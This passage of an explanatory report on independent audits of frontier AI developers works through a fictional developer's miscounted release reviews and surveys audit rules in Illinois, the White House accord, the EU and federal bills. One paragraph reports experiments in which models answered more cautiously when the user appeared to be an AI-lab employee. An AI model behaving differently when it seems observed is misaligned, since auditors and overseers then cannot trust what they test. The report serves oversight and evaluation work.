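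One proposal is an "automatability trigger", under which a duty takes effect only once a tool exists that makes compliance cheap. An example is a ban on the unauthorised export of models that would greatly help an amateur to make a pathogen. The ban would begin only when an automated test could identify such models with error rates of at most 1 per cent, for no more than $10,000 per model. These figures are illustrative. A regulator might also presume that companies using an approved tool comply, or inspect them less often.

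The argument about cost is convincing for large parts of the audit trail, and there is no need to wait. Ojewale and colleagues published a small open-source library that records training runs when a developer adds a few lines of code, along with a command that prompts managers for the reasons behind an approval. Hashing a million entries costs almost nothing. A trigger for basic record-keeping would therefore already be met.

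Software won't do much to reduce other compliance burdens. O'Keefe and Frazier mention tasks that need human input, physical security and waiting periods. Better software won't shorten the 20 business days that the EU Code recommends for evaluators, for example. They also concede that a trigger could come too late, because a model might learn to help with pathogens before any tool can cheaply detect that ability. This is a serious weakness, since developers would have the least oversight when a new danger appeared.

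Missing records also do more harm when compliance checks are automated. Marino and Lane, who think automated compliance is inevitable, warn that a checker with incomplete information will pass systems that break the rules. The information must also be current and, if it comes from untrusted sources, verifiable. They call verification without direct access to the material an open problem. If Larkfield's checker had read only the deployment system's log, it would have passed the July release, which did not go through that system, every day until somebody looked at the invoices.

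O'Keefe and Frazier would deny the benefits of an approved tool to a company that fed it incomplete or misleading information. A regulator could enforce this only by learning what the company had omitted, which again requires a record that the company didn't write. O'Keefe and Frazier also note that someone could use an automated test for dangerous abilities to train a model to have them. A developer could misuse a compliance checker more mildly by rewording a risk assessment and resubmitting it until it passed. The log should therefore include every attempt, numbered from the first, including the failures.

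## How an auditor tests a compliance report

An auditor can use the audit trail to test what a developer reports. Larkfield, the fictional developer, reported that 57 of its 60 releases in 2026 (95 per cent) had a signed review before launch. Early in 2027, an outside auditor tests that claim against the audit trail.

### Agreeing on scope and criteria

The auditor and Larkfield start by writing down what she will test: the count of 57 out of 60, the control that blocks unreviewed launches, the rules on who may open model weights, and the cybersecurity test of the May model. She won't judge whether the reviewers decided wisely. Her criteria are the version of the framework that applied in 2026 and the definition of a release that Larkfield printed beside its figure. The next version of the framework also counts changes to safety filters as releases, so she and Larkfield have to agree on the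 criteria before she counts anything.

Homewood and colleagues, a group led from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describe three ways for a reviewer to grade a company against its framework. The first is to grade each promise as the company wrote it, which takes few resources but leaves a lot to interpretation. The second is to work from a list of controls for each promise and test a random selection of them. The third is to grade how mature each process is, on a five-level scale from "reactive" to "optimized".

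A list of controls suits Larkfield's promise, because a launch either waited for a signature or it didn't. A maturity scale is more useful for work that a company can do well or badly, such as forecasting when models will reach a dangerous capability. But a company complies under a maturity scale once its process reaches a target level, often the third of five, so a developer with a well-documented review process could presumably comply in a year when it skipped a review.

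Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results, so that they can't adjust the test to fit the findings. They also want auditors to be free to widen the scope when something unexpected turns up. An auditor can do both if she records when and why she added each test.

### Access to records and people

Homewood and colleagues sort a reviewer's sources into four tiers:

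- Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show how a company means to govern itself.
- Procedural sources include internal reports and approval emails.
- Operational sources include staff interviews and meetings that the reviewer attends.
- Technical sources include system logs, test results and live tests of the company's models.

At Larkfield, the organisation chart shows who may sign a review, and an approval email shows that someone signed it. An interview might reveal that the reviewer signs whatever arrives on a Friday afternoon without checking it. The auditor needs the logs to establish when the model launched, because none of the other evidence shows this.

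Deeper access also creates more risk for the company. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Larkfield therefore logs every file the auditor opens, as it does for its own staff.

Auditors mainly need access to people, according to Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. But staff may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, or because a delayed launch would cost all of them money. Private interviews and anonymous surveys help with this, but not with poor memory. When Kim and colleagues interviewed people about two AI systems, members of both teams had left or joined along the way,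 and one person found it "a little messy" to recall work from long before.

The contract should name the records the auditor will get and how quickly, since she can't rely on established practice. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) said that no standards yet existed for what evaluators working inside a developer should see or how they should report. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, with a fair process for settling disputes.

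### Following one release from start to finish

Auditors usually begin fieldwork with a walkthrough, tracing one case through the whole process. Larkfield's auditor picks the release of 18 May and asks each person involved to show her on their own screen what they did. The tester opens the raw output and finds the 40 tasks that crashed. The reviewer shows his signature, and the auditor checks it against the hash she has held since that night. An engineer then tries to launch a version without a review number, and the deployment system blocks it.

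While they wait for the system to reset, the engineer mentions that a dozen outside developers had been trying an earlier version since late April. The auditor asks how they got it and learns that engineers can load a model as a "preview" without a review number, because whoever designed the system assumed that only staff would use previews.

One case is weak evidence of how often a control works. But the preview route wasn't in any document Larkfield gave her, so she could have read the whole file without learning about it.

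### Judging the design of the control

Before testing whether a control worked, the auditor checks whether it would achieve its purpose if everyone used it exactly as intended. Larkfield's control would not. Under Larkfield's framework, any new model weights offered to anyone outside the company are a release, so an engineer could follow every instruction in the deployment manual and still break the company's promise.

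She finds another weakness in the override that a senior manager used in November. One person can switch the check off alone. A better design would require a second person from another team to agree.

The design also changed during the year. Larkfield closed the emergency route on 30 April and brought customised models into the system on 30 September, so the auditor judges each period separately. A control that was sound in December may not have been sound in March. She already knows that the system doesn't block previews, so she needs to find out how many releases went through that gap rather than test whether it exists.

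### The recount

The auditor asks the engineers who run the servers for the deployment logs for all of 2026. The logs record the fingerprint of every model the system loaded and who could use it. She checks them against Larkfield's list in both directions. Every release on the list appears in the logs, but the logs contain six more releases, all previews for outside developers. None had a signed review before those developers got the model.

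| | Larkfield's report | Auditor's recount |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | 60 | 66 |
| With a signed review before launch | 57 | 57 |
| Without one | 3 | 9 |
| Share reviewed in time | 95 per cent | 86 per cent |
| Major releases reviewed in time | 7 of 8 (87.5 per cent) | 7 of 10 (70 per cent) |

Larkfield's staff had exported only the entries marked "launch", which left out the previews. They sensibly checked the list against customer invoices, but the previews were free, so no invoices existed for them. This looks like an honest mistake. The auditor still checks who chose the export settings and when, because if somebody left the previews out on purpose, she would have to trust the company's other statements less.

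There are only 66 releases, so the auditor examines all of them instead of taking a sample. She finds the 57 signatures valid because each came from someone with authority, named the right version and was given before the launch.

The 2025 baseline is now in doubt too, because Larkfield's figure of 30 out of 50 came from the same kind of export. If the company also gave out previews that year, 60 per cent is too high, and the improvement may be larger than it looks. Until someone recounts 2025 from that year's logs, the auditor can confirm the result for 2026 but not the amount of progress.

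### Testing a sample

Some controls operate too often for an auditor to examine every case by hand. At Larkfield, staff and software made 40,000 requests to open model weights in 2026, and each needed approval from someone other than the requester. The auditor draws 59 requests at random from the whole year and finds a proper approval for every one.

Suppose 5 per cent of all requests lacked approval. A request drawn at random would then have a 95 per cent chance of being approved, and the chance that all 59 requests in a random sample were approved would be 0.95^59, or about 4.8 per cent. That chance would be even smaller if more requests lacked approval. An auditor who finds no unapproved requests in such a sample can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 5 per cent of all requests lacked approval.

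If one request in the sample had lacked approval, she would have needed 93 cases to support the same conclusion. She should decide on the larger sample in advance. If she starts with 59 and adds another 34 only after finding a deviation, a control that fails 5 per cent of the time will pass her test about 7.5 per cent of the time, so her confidence is about 92.5 per cent rather than 95. She also can't replace an awkward case with another. If Larkfield can't find the approval for a request, she counts it as a deviation, because otherwise the company could improve its result by losing records.

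The calculation is valid only if the auditor picks the cases herself, at random, from a complete list. If Larkfield chose the fifty-nine requests, finding no problems in them would be weak evidence about the rest.

A rate below 5 per cent could still mean almost 2,000 improper requests out of 40,000. To bring the limit down to 0.1 per cent, the auditor would need about 2,995 clean cases, and there could still be nearly 40 improper requests. A thief needs only one improper request, and if there was exactly one in the year, a sample of 59 had about a 0.15 per cent chance of including it.

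So sampling works well for checking whether staff generally follow a rule, but it is a poor way to rule out a rare disaster. Better ways to look for one include having software compare all 40,000 requests with the list of approvals, reading the unusual requests (such as very large transfers or those made at three in the morning), and asking a colleague to request weights he has no right to see. None of these checks would find someone who copied the weights without leaving a log entry, so security testers would have to look for that.

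### Repeating the company's own tests

Larkfield's May model solved 90 of 300 hacking tasks, or 30 per cent, and the framework calls for stronger safeguards at 40 per cent. An auditor can confirm from the file that Larkfield recorded 30 per cent, and can check whether that score is right by running the test again.

The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways for outsiders to confirm a developer's assessment. In replication testing, they rerun the test, usually where a result is surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. In a methodology review, they check whether the test measures the right thing, for example whether a hacking exercise shows real offensive skill or only skill at solving puzzles. In a holistic review, they look for gaps in the reasoning from the results to the decision to launch, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

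Replication, methodology review and holistic review each miss problems that the others might catch. Replication would probably have exposed the crashed test computers behind Larkfield's first score of 26 per cent. A methodology review would not have, because the flaw was in how the test ran. But an auditor could replicate a badly chosen test perfectly and get the same useless number. Holistic reviewers work from documents, which describe how safeguards should work and may contain little information about how they work in practice.

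Models also don't give the same answer every time. If the auditor reran the 300 tasks and the model solved 96, she would have no reason to doubt Larkfield's 90, since a gap of up to about 20 tasks could be due to chance. If it solved 130, or 43 per cent, she would want an explanation before anyone relied on the risk assessment.

A newer difficulty is that a model may behave differently for an auditor than for a customer. Krywko describes experiments in which the research lab Transluce kept the task the same and changed only who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI lab's employee. Newer models' written reasoning no longer shows this. An auditor can reduce the problem by testing through an ordinary customer account as well as an official one, though Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says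 the field doesn't really know how to solve it.

### Deciding whether the error is material

Larkfield argues that the six missing previews don't matter much. It had already admitted falling short of its 100 per cent target, and 86 per cent is still well above the 60 per cent it reported for 2025. Only a few dozen developers, all under contract, used the previews.

The auditor disagrees. The number of releases without a timely review has risen from three to nine. A reader of the original report would have thought the control had a few isolated failures, each with its own cause and repair, when an entire route to outside users had no control. The April preview matters most, because Larkfield gave outsiders that model before finishing tests of whether the model could break into computer networks. The omission is material because a customer or regulator who knew all this would judge the company's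 safeguards differently.

An auditor can't settle every case of this kind by counting. If Larkfield had left out a single release, its figure would have fallen only to 57 of 61, or 93 per cent. But if that one model gave real help with making a biological weapon, the omission would matter more than all six previews. Auditors of company accounts often start from a rule of thumb, such as a share of profit, and then adjust it for errors that are small but serious. Auditors of AI developers have no agreed figure to start from, so they should write down their reasons at the time and show them to readers.

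Larkfield can correct its report before it publishes the audit. Brundage and colleagues think companies should get a chance to point out factual errors in an auditor's draft and have their objections recorded. If Larkfield corrects the figure to 57 of 66 and explains the correction, the auditor can confirm the report, although the nine deviations remain.

### Writing the conclusion

An auditor can give limited or reasonable assurance, depending on how much work she does. For limited assurance, she mostly asks questions, reads documents and compares totals, and she words her conclusion negatively: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that Larkfield's figure is materially wrong." For reasonable assurance, she tests the controls and the underlying records until the remaining risk of a material error is low, and then gives a positive opinion.

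An auditor doing limited work at Larkfield might well have read the list, matched it to the invoices and stopped. She could then have truthfully signed the negatively worded conclusion with the figure still wrong by nine percentage points.

Under the accountants' standard ISAE 3000, the conclusion takes one of four forms.

| Form | When an auditor uses it | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | She has enough evidence and finds no material error | "In our opinion, Larkfield's statement that 57 of 66 releases had a signed review before launch is accurate in all material respects." |
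| Qualified | One part is materially wrong, or she could not test it, but the rest holds | "In our opinion, except for the omission of six preview releases, Larkfield's report is accurate in all material respects." |
| Adverse | The errors are so serious and widespread that the report as a whole misleads | "In our opinion, because Larkfield omitted releases throughout the year, its report does not fairly present its compliance." |
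| Disclaimed | She could not get the evidence she needed, and the gap might affect the whole report | "Because Larkfield did not give us its deployment logs, we express no conclusion on its report." |

If Larkfield refused to correct its figure, the auditor would have to choose between a qualified and an adverse conclusion. In a report on 20 duties, one wrong count probably calls for a qualified conclusion. If the report is mainly about reviews before launch, the same error undermines nearly all of it, which would favor an adverse conclusion.

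Readers should treat a disclaimer as a warning about the auditor's access and draw no conclusion from it about the company's conduct. Kim and colleagues built the same idea into their prototype for auditing AI systems. The lowest of its four grades is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". The other three require adequate access and range from failing baseline expectations to following best practice. This stops a company from getting a middling grade by withholding evidence that would have led to a bad one.

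The public may see little of this. Homewood and colleagues list options from saying nothing to publishing a detailed report with planned fixes. They suggest that the reviewer could write any public summary to reduce bias, as often happens in finance. Outsiders learn very little from an announcement only that a review took place, because Larkfield could make it after any of the four conclusions.

### How deep an audit should go

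The terms "limited assurance" and "reasonable assurance" come from accounting, where the records are familiar and auditors rarely suspect that a whole business unit is missing. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for audits of frontier developers. Their cost figures are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor can detect | What she could miss |
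|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | At least several months; $1 million or more | A partial view of the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across several teams | Negligence; selective reporting of good test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas she examines | Problems in areas she did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
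| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Full access for several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of yet |

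AAL-1 is the recommended minimum for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the most advanced companies, which could be defined as those whose systems came within three months of the state of the art in the past year. AAL-4 draws on arms treaty inspections and might one day let the United States and China check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

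The levels are partly meant to prevent what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor's conclusion is true of what she examined but not of the company as a whole. She might confirm that the best-known product has good safeguards while a few partners have access to a riskier version. Larkfield's previews fit this description closely. At AAL-1, an auditor would largely trust the list of 60 releases and would probably miss the previews. At AAL-2, she would have a fair chance of finding them, but only if she asked for the right logs.

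The cost of AAL-2 is a weak objection for the largest developers. The heavier duties in the state laws begin at $500 million in revenue, and a million dollars is 0.2 per cent of that. Cost is a stronger objection for small companies, because some costs, such as negotiating the contract and preparing staff, are no lower for smaller developers.

Finding people who can do the work is harder. Chiodo says an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, since nobody can audit a role they don't understand. The necessary technology is also immature. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial of secure hardware for confidential tests, but it covered only small systems that no customer used. They expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of 2026 if companies invested in standard methods and in ways to protect their secrets. Anthropic's September 2026 statement about missing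 standards suggests that at least part of that work was late. Brundage and colleagues gave 2027 as an uncertain estimate for both AAL-3 and AAL-4, assuming significant investment soon.

Another problem is that a finding about a model's behaviour can be out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want conclusions to lapse automatically when a stated condition changes, such as the model version. This matters less for a compliance count, because later changes can't alter the fact that 57 of Larkfield's 66 releases in 2026 had a timely review. But a statement that the preview route now requires one could become false with the next software update.

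GovAI's paper offers developers a more modest set of choices for voluntary reviews. The "Big Four" are the accounting firms KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
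| Method | Grade the framework as written | Short list of controls | Full list of controls |
| Public disclosure | That the review took place | Overall result | Summary report |
| Response to failures | Delay nothing | Delay some actions until a few key areas comply | Delay some actions until key areas comply |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version would do little for Larkfield's readers, because a reviewer with only organisation charts and board minutes could not have tested the 57, let alone found the missing six. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that structural evidence alone gives limited assurance of actual compliance. A company might still reasonably start with the minimalist version to learn how to host a reviewer, as long as it doesn't advertise the result as proof that it kept its promises.

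### Outside reviews in practice

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried their prototype on two systems much simpler than a frontier model. One tagged business documents at a large private firm, which had already shut the tool down, and the other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first system and seven about the second, for one to two hours each.

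The interviews revealed problems that a purely technical test would probably have missed. The firm had built its tool largely because managers wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, and the team had not properly consulted the intended users. At the housing agency, a user could find no concrete information on what the system did for people who needed homes.

But the researchers collected no data, performance figures or documentation from either system, so they tested only the part of the method that relies on what people say. They also used the first case to design their grading scale, so that case is a weak test of the scale. One of the six experts they consulted thought the method suited general-purpose AI less well, and another couldn't imagine any organisation he or she had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment. At Larkfield, interviews like these could have revealed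 the preview route, but not that six releases had gone through it.

In spring 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report that argued Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes what the reviewers saw and when. On 6 March, Anthropic gave a small METR team a confidential supplement with an internal review, some monitoring results and the questions from a staff survey. METR sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements on 25 March and its finished reviews on 27 April.

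The survey, Anthropic's main evidence, asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability they could choose was "<50% chance", so even a unanimous result would have been compatible with a 40 per cent chance. Five people at first gave another answer. Anthropic followed up with them, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from the company's private messages that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct result was 15 of 16, with one answer missing.

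METR grades its criticisms by severity, which is a practical way to handle materiality. A minor issue is very unlikely to change a report's key conclusion. A significant one adds real uncertainty but doesn't overturn the conclusion, and a critical one is likely to affect it. METR graded the miscounted answer as significant. It expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it also wrote an updated review without that criticism, and published both. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original review, which shows what the auditor found before the company fixed it.

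In its overall verdict, METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged that the report's evidence did not establish this. It relied instead on its own tests and on the months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field. With only the original report to go on, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. A verdict of just "agrees" or "disagrees" would have hidden the most useful part of the finding, which is that METR's agreement depended on evidence from outside the report.

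METR reviewed an argument about risk, so it did not test whether staff had followed Anthropic's procedures. It also depended on Anthropic for much of its evidence, and saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations with the five employees. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, and did neither. Even an unused veto weakens a published review, because readers can't know whether the company would have allowed a harsher one. METR said it wanted to limit such rights to redactions in future.

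The terms have since improved. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

Redaction still seriously limits what readers of a published assessment can check. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. The assessment discloses this at the top and includes a table of the important evidence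 METR could and could not discuss. METR also says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so other experts can't check from the published version whether METR chose the right one.

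## The audits that AI laws and pledges require

METR examined Anthropic's work because the company gave it access. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire one by the end of 2026.

### The Illinois audit clause

A company must "annually retain" an independent third party starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The Illinois General Assembly set no deadline for completing the audit and did not specify which period it must cover. A developer that hired its first auditor in December 2028 and got the report the following summer could argue that it had complied.

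The statute requires an audit of compliance only with "this Section", which contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, the ban on misleading statements, and the rules on redaction. Incident deadlines are in another section, so the auditor need not check whether the developer reported a death to the state within 72 hours. The auditor will still see something of how the developer handles incidents, because the developer must follow its framework, which must cover this. Summaries can make the audit sound broader, as when the law firm Cooley (2026) describes it as an audit of compliance with the Act.

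She has a right to all the materials she reasonably needs, although nobody has the job of settling disputes about what those are. If Larkfield, the fictional developer, refused to hand over its deployment logs, her best remedy would be to disclose the refusal in her report. The report must contain:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations
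- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including the authority of the senior staff responsible
- the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest, and how the auditor manages them
- the methods and the kinds of information she reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature

The Act doesn't define "substantially complied". Auditors might disagree about whether the phrase applies to Larkfield's 57 timely reviews in 66 releases, so readers will learn more from the list of deviations than from the verdict.

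### Which version the state receives

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a short overview of the findings and a redacted copy. Under the statute, the developer also sends the redacted copy to officials, and officials who ask for access to the report get it with redactions too. Cooley mentions a redacted version for the public and "the audit report" for officials, which could wrongly suggest that officials see everything.

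The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Larkfield could black out the auditor's account of its preview route because attackers might exploit it. That may justify keeping the details from the public, but the officials who enforce the law would also learn little more than that Larkfield had withheld something about security.

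The legislature could have avoided this. The Act already exempts the full report and the auditor's working papers from freedom-of-information requests when the state holds them, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain a full copy sometimes, perhaps through an investigation. Illinois could give officials the full report every year without making it public.

A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish the report or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately deep audit costs $1 million or more, so the first fine for skipping an audit might be smaller than the auditor's bill. Bad publicity and the higher limit for later violations are probably stronger deterrents. The Act has no penalty for an auditor who does the work badly.

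### Why the audit tests procedure

The audited section does not limit how dangerous a model may be. Larkfield's framework calls for stronger safeguards once a model solves 40 per cent of its hacking tasks. If Larkfield raised that threshold to 80 per cent and published the change and a justification within 30 days, an auditor could find that it had complied. Larkfield could then omit the stronger safeguards when launching a model that solved 70 per cent of the tasks.

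The ban on misleading statements covers statements about catastrophic risk as well as compliance, which brings the audit closer to assessing safety. If Larkfield says publicly that its model poses no serious hacking risk, an auditor can't judge that claim without looking at the tests behind it. The Act leaves unclear whether she must rerun those tests or can just confirm that Larkfield has a file supporting the claim.

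### Standards that do not exist yet

The Illinois statute calls for audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are an established set of rules for auditing financial statements, but frontier AI has no settled equivalent. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in the newspaper column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the statute describes a profession that doesn't exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly found that the third-party audits in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules rely on methods and documents that nobody has produced yet.

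This is a smaller problem for questions of procedure than for questions of safety. An auditor can use the accounting standard ISAE 3000, or its American counterparts, to plan the work, gather evidence and word her opinion. That is enough to establish whether reviews came before launches. But accounting standards don't specify how many attempts a model should get at a hacking task, or how much evidence an auditor needs to accept that a safeguard works.

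They also don't settle how deep an AI audit should go. A three-week document review and a year-long test of logs could both pass as the audit that Illinois requires. The Act doesn't direct any agency to write more specific standards, so for now readers will have to judge each audit largely by its description of methods.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

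1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They also guard against models hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

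The fourth layer is valuable because a finding reaches people who don't run the safety programme and can overrule those who do. The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan reports the commitments, with SpaceX now listed instead of xAI.

| What each company promised | Due |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff that monitors model safety | 31 December 2026 |
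| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum company standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent directors (an aim, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

The auditor's job is unclear. Under the accord, she assesses whether the company's controls work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". She could do much of the assessment of controls from records, but monitoring model safety would require her to keep testing the models. The board committee's target date is only a month after the deadline for hiring her, so the committee may meet before she has found anything.

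The accord sets no criteria for the audit either. In an opinion article in *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) complains that it doesn't define who may do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but the criticism seems right. The companies also haven't committed to publishing the results, so one could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive a damning report in June and show it only to its directors.

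There is no penalty for missing a deadline. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the parties announced no way to enforce it. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might still face a lawsuit for deceiving customers or investors. The task force can also apply political pressure. When it started work in October, it told AI labs to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

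Signatories can fill some of these gaps themselves. Anthropic works with METR, Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio. It says that METR will publish its results and that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Because the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", these arrangements may already satisfy it. Eleven days before the signing, more than 100 researchers and others had used the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) to ask for firmer terms. They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and to be open about their methods, findings and access, which would help outsiders tell a serious audit from a nominal one.

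### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act does not require frontier developers to hire a compliance auditor, though signatories of the Code of Practice should use outside evaluators. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to check compliance itself by demanding documents and information from developers. It can also evaluate a model directly, with access to source code if necessary, and appoint independent experts to help. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

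Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, that is $600 million, or 600 times the Illinois limit for a first violation. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing access to a model or for answering a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, without having to prove that the model is dangerous.

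Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the Act, so the Commission has less power over older models for now. The Commission has had its new powers for only four months. It took almost two years to fine the social network X under the EU's law on online platforms, and a case against an AI developer could easily take as long. Demands for information may have an effect much sooner, but outsiders may not hear about them.

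### Federal proposals

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would require every large frontier developer to hire an auditor each year to check whether the developer followed its own framework. Very large frontier developers would also need an independent verification organisation (IVO), an outside body licensed by the government, to assess whether their framework and safeguards are good enough.

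The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, likes this arrangement because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute and lets them change with the technology. Federal officials would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, which should make it harder for a developer to pass its audit by promising very little.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would classify a company as a large developer if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would cover a start-up that spends heavily to train a frontier model but earns too little for the Illinois law to apply. The very large category starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending.

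An IVO would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is much more relevant than checking whether a manager signed a form, but it isn't reliable yet. Two IVOs could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about how many lives its future medical discoveries might save, and a developer with very optimistic forecasts could justify almost any risk.

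Under the bill, an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only with a new finding. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and breaking the audit rules up to $1 million a day.

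CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill in September, including independent audits. It was the company's first endorsement of a federal mandate for outside assessment. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill looks unlikely to pass for now because Trump opposes federal AI legislation and the Speaker of the House called consensus "elusive", Duball reports.

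Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft bill of its own. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The evaluators too would report imminent dangers within 72 hours. But only a judge could halt a model, and only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

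*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft bill might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic's spokesperson called its proposals "sensible policies". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to revise the draft after similar complaints from safety advocates.

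| | Illinois law | White House accord | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audits from 2028 | Voluntary; auditor due by 31 December 2026 | Pending in a House committee | Circulated privately; under revision |
| What the outsider checks | Framework and related duties | Whether controls work | Compliance; for very large developers, also whether safeguards are adequate | Developers and their models |
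| How often | Yearly | Not specified | Yearly audit; continuing IVO assessment | Periodically |
| Who learns the result | Public and officials, with redactions | Board committee | Public and officials, with redactions | Commerce Department, for imminent dangers |
| Who could halt a model | Nobody, under this Act | Nobody outside the company | Secretary of Commerce | A judge |

Both federal drafts would override some state laws. The FRONTIER Act targets the California, New York and Illinois statutes, so if Congress passed it before 2028, the Illinois audit might never take place.

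### What happens after a finding

Suppose Larkfield repeated its 2026 mistakes in 2028, and on 1 March 2029 its Illinois auditor reported nine releases without a timely review, though Larkfield had admitted only three.

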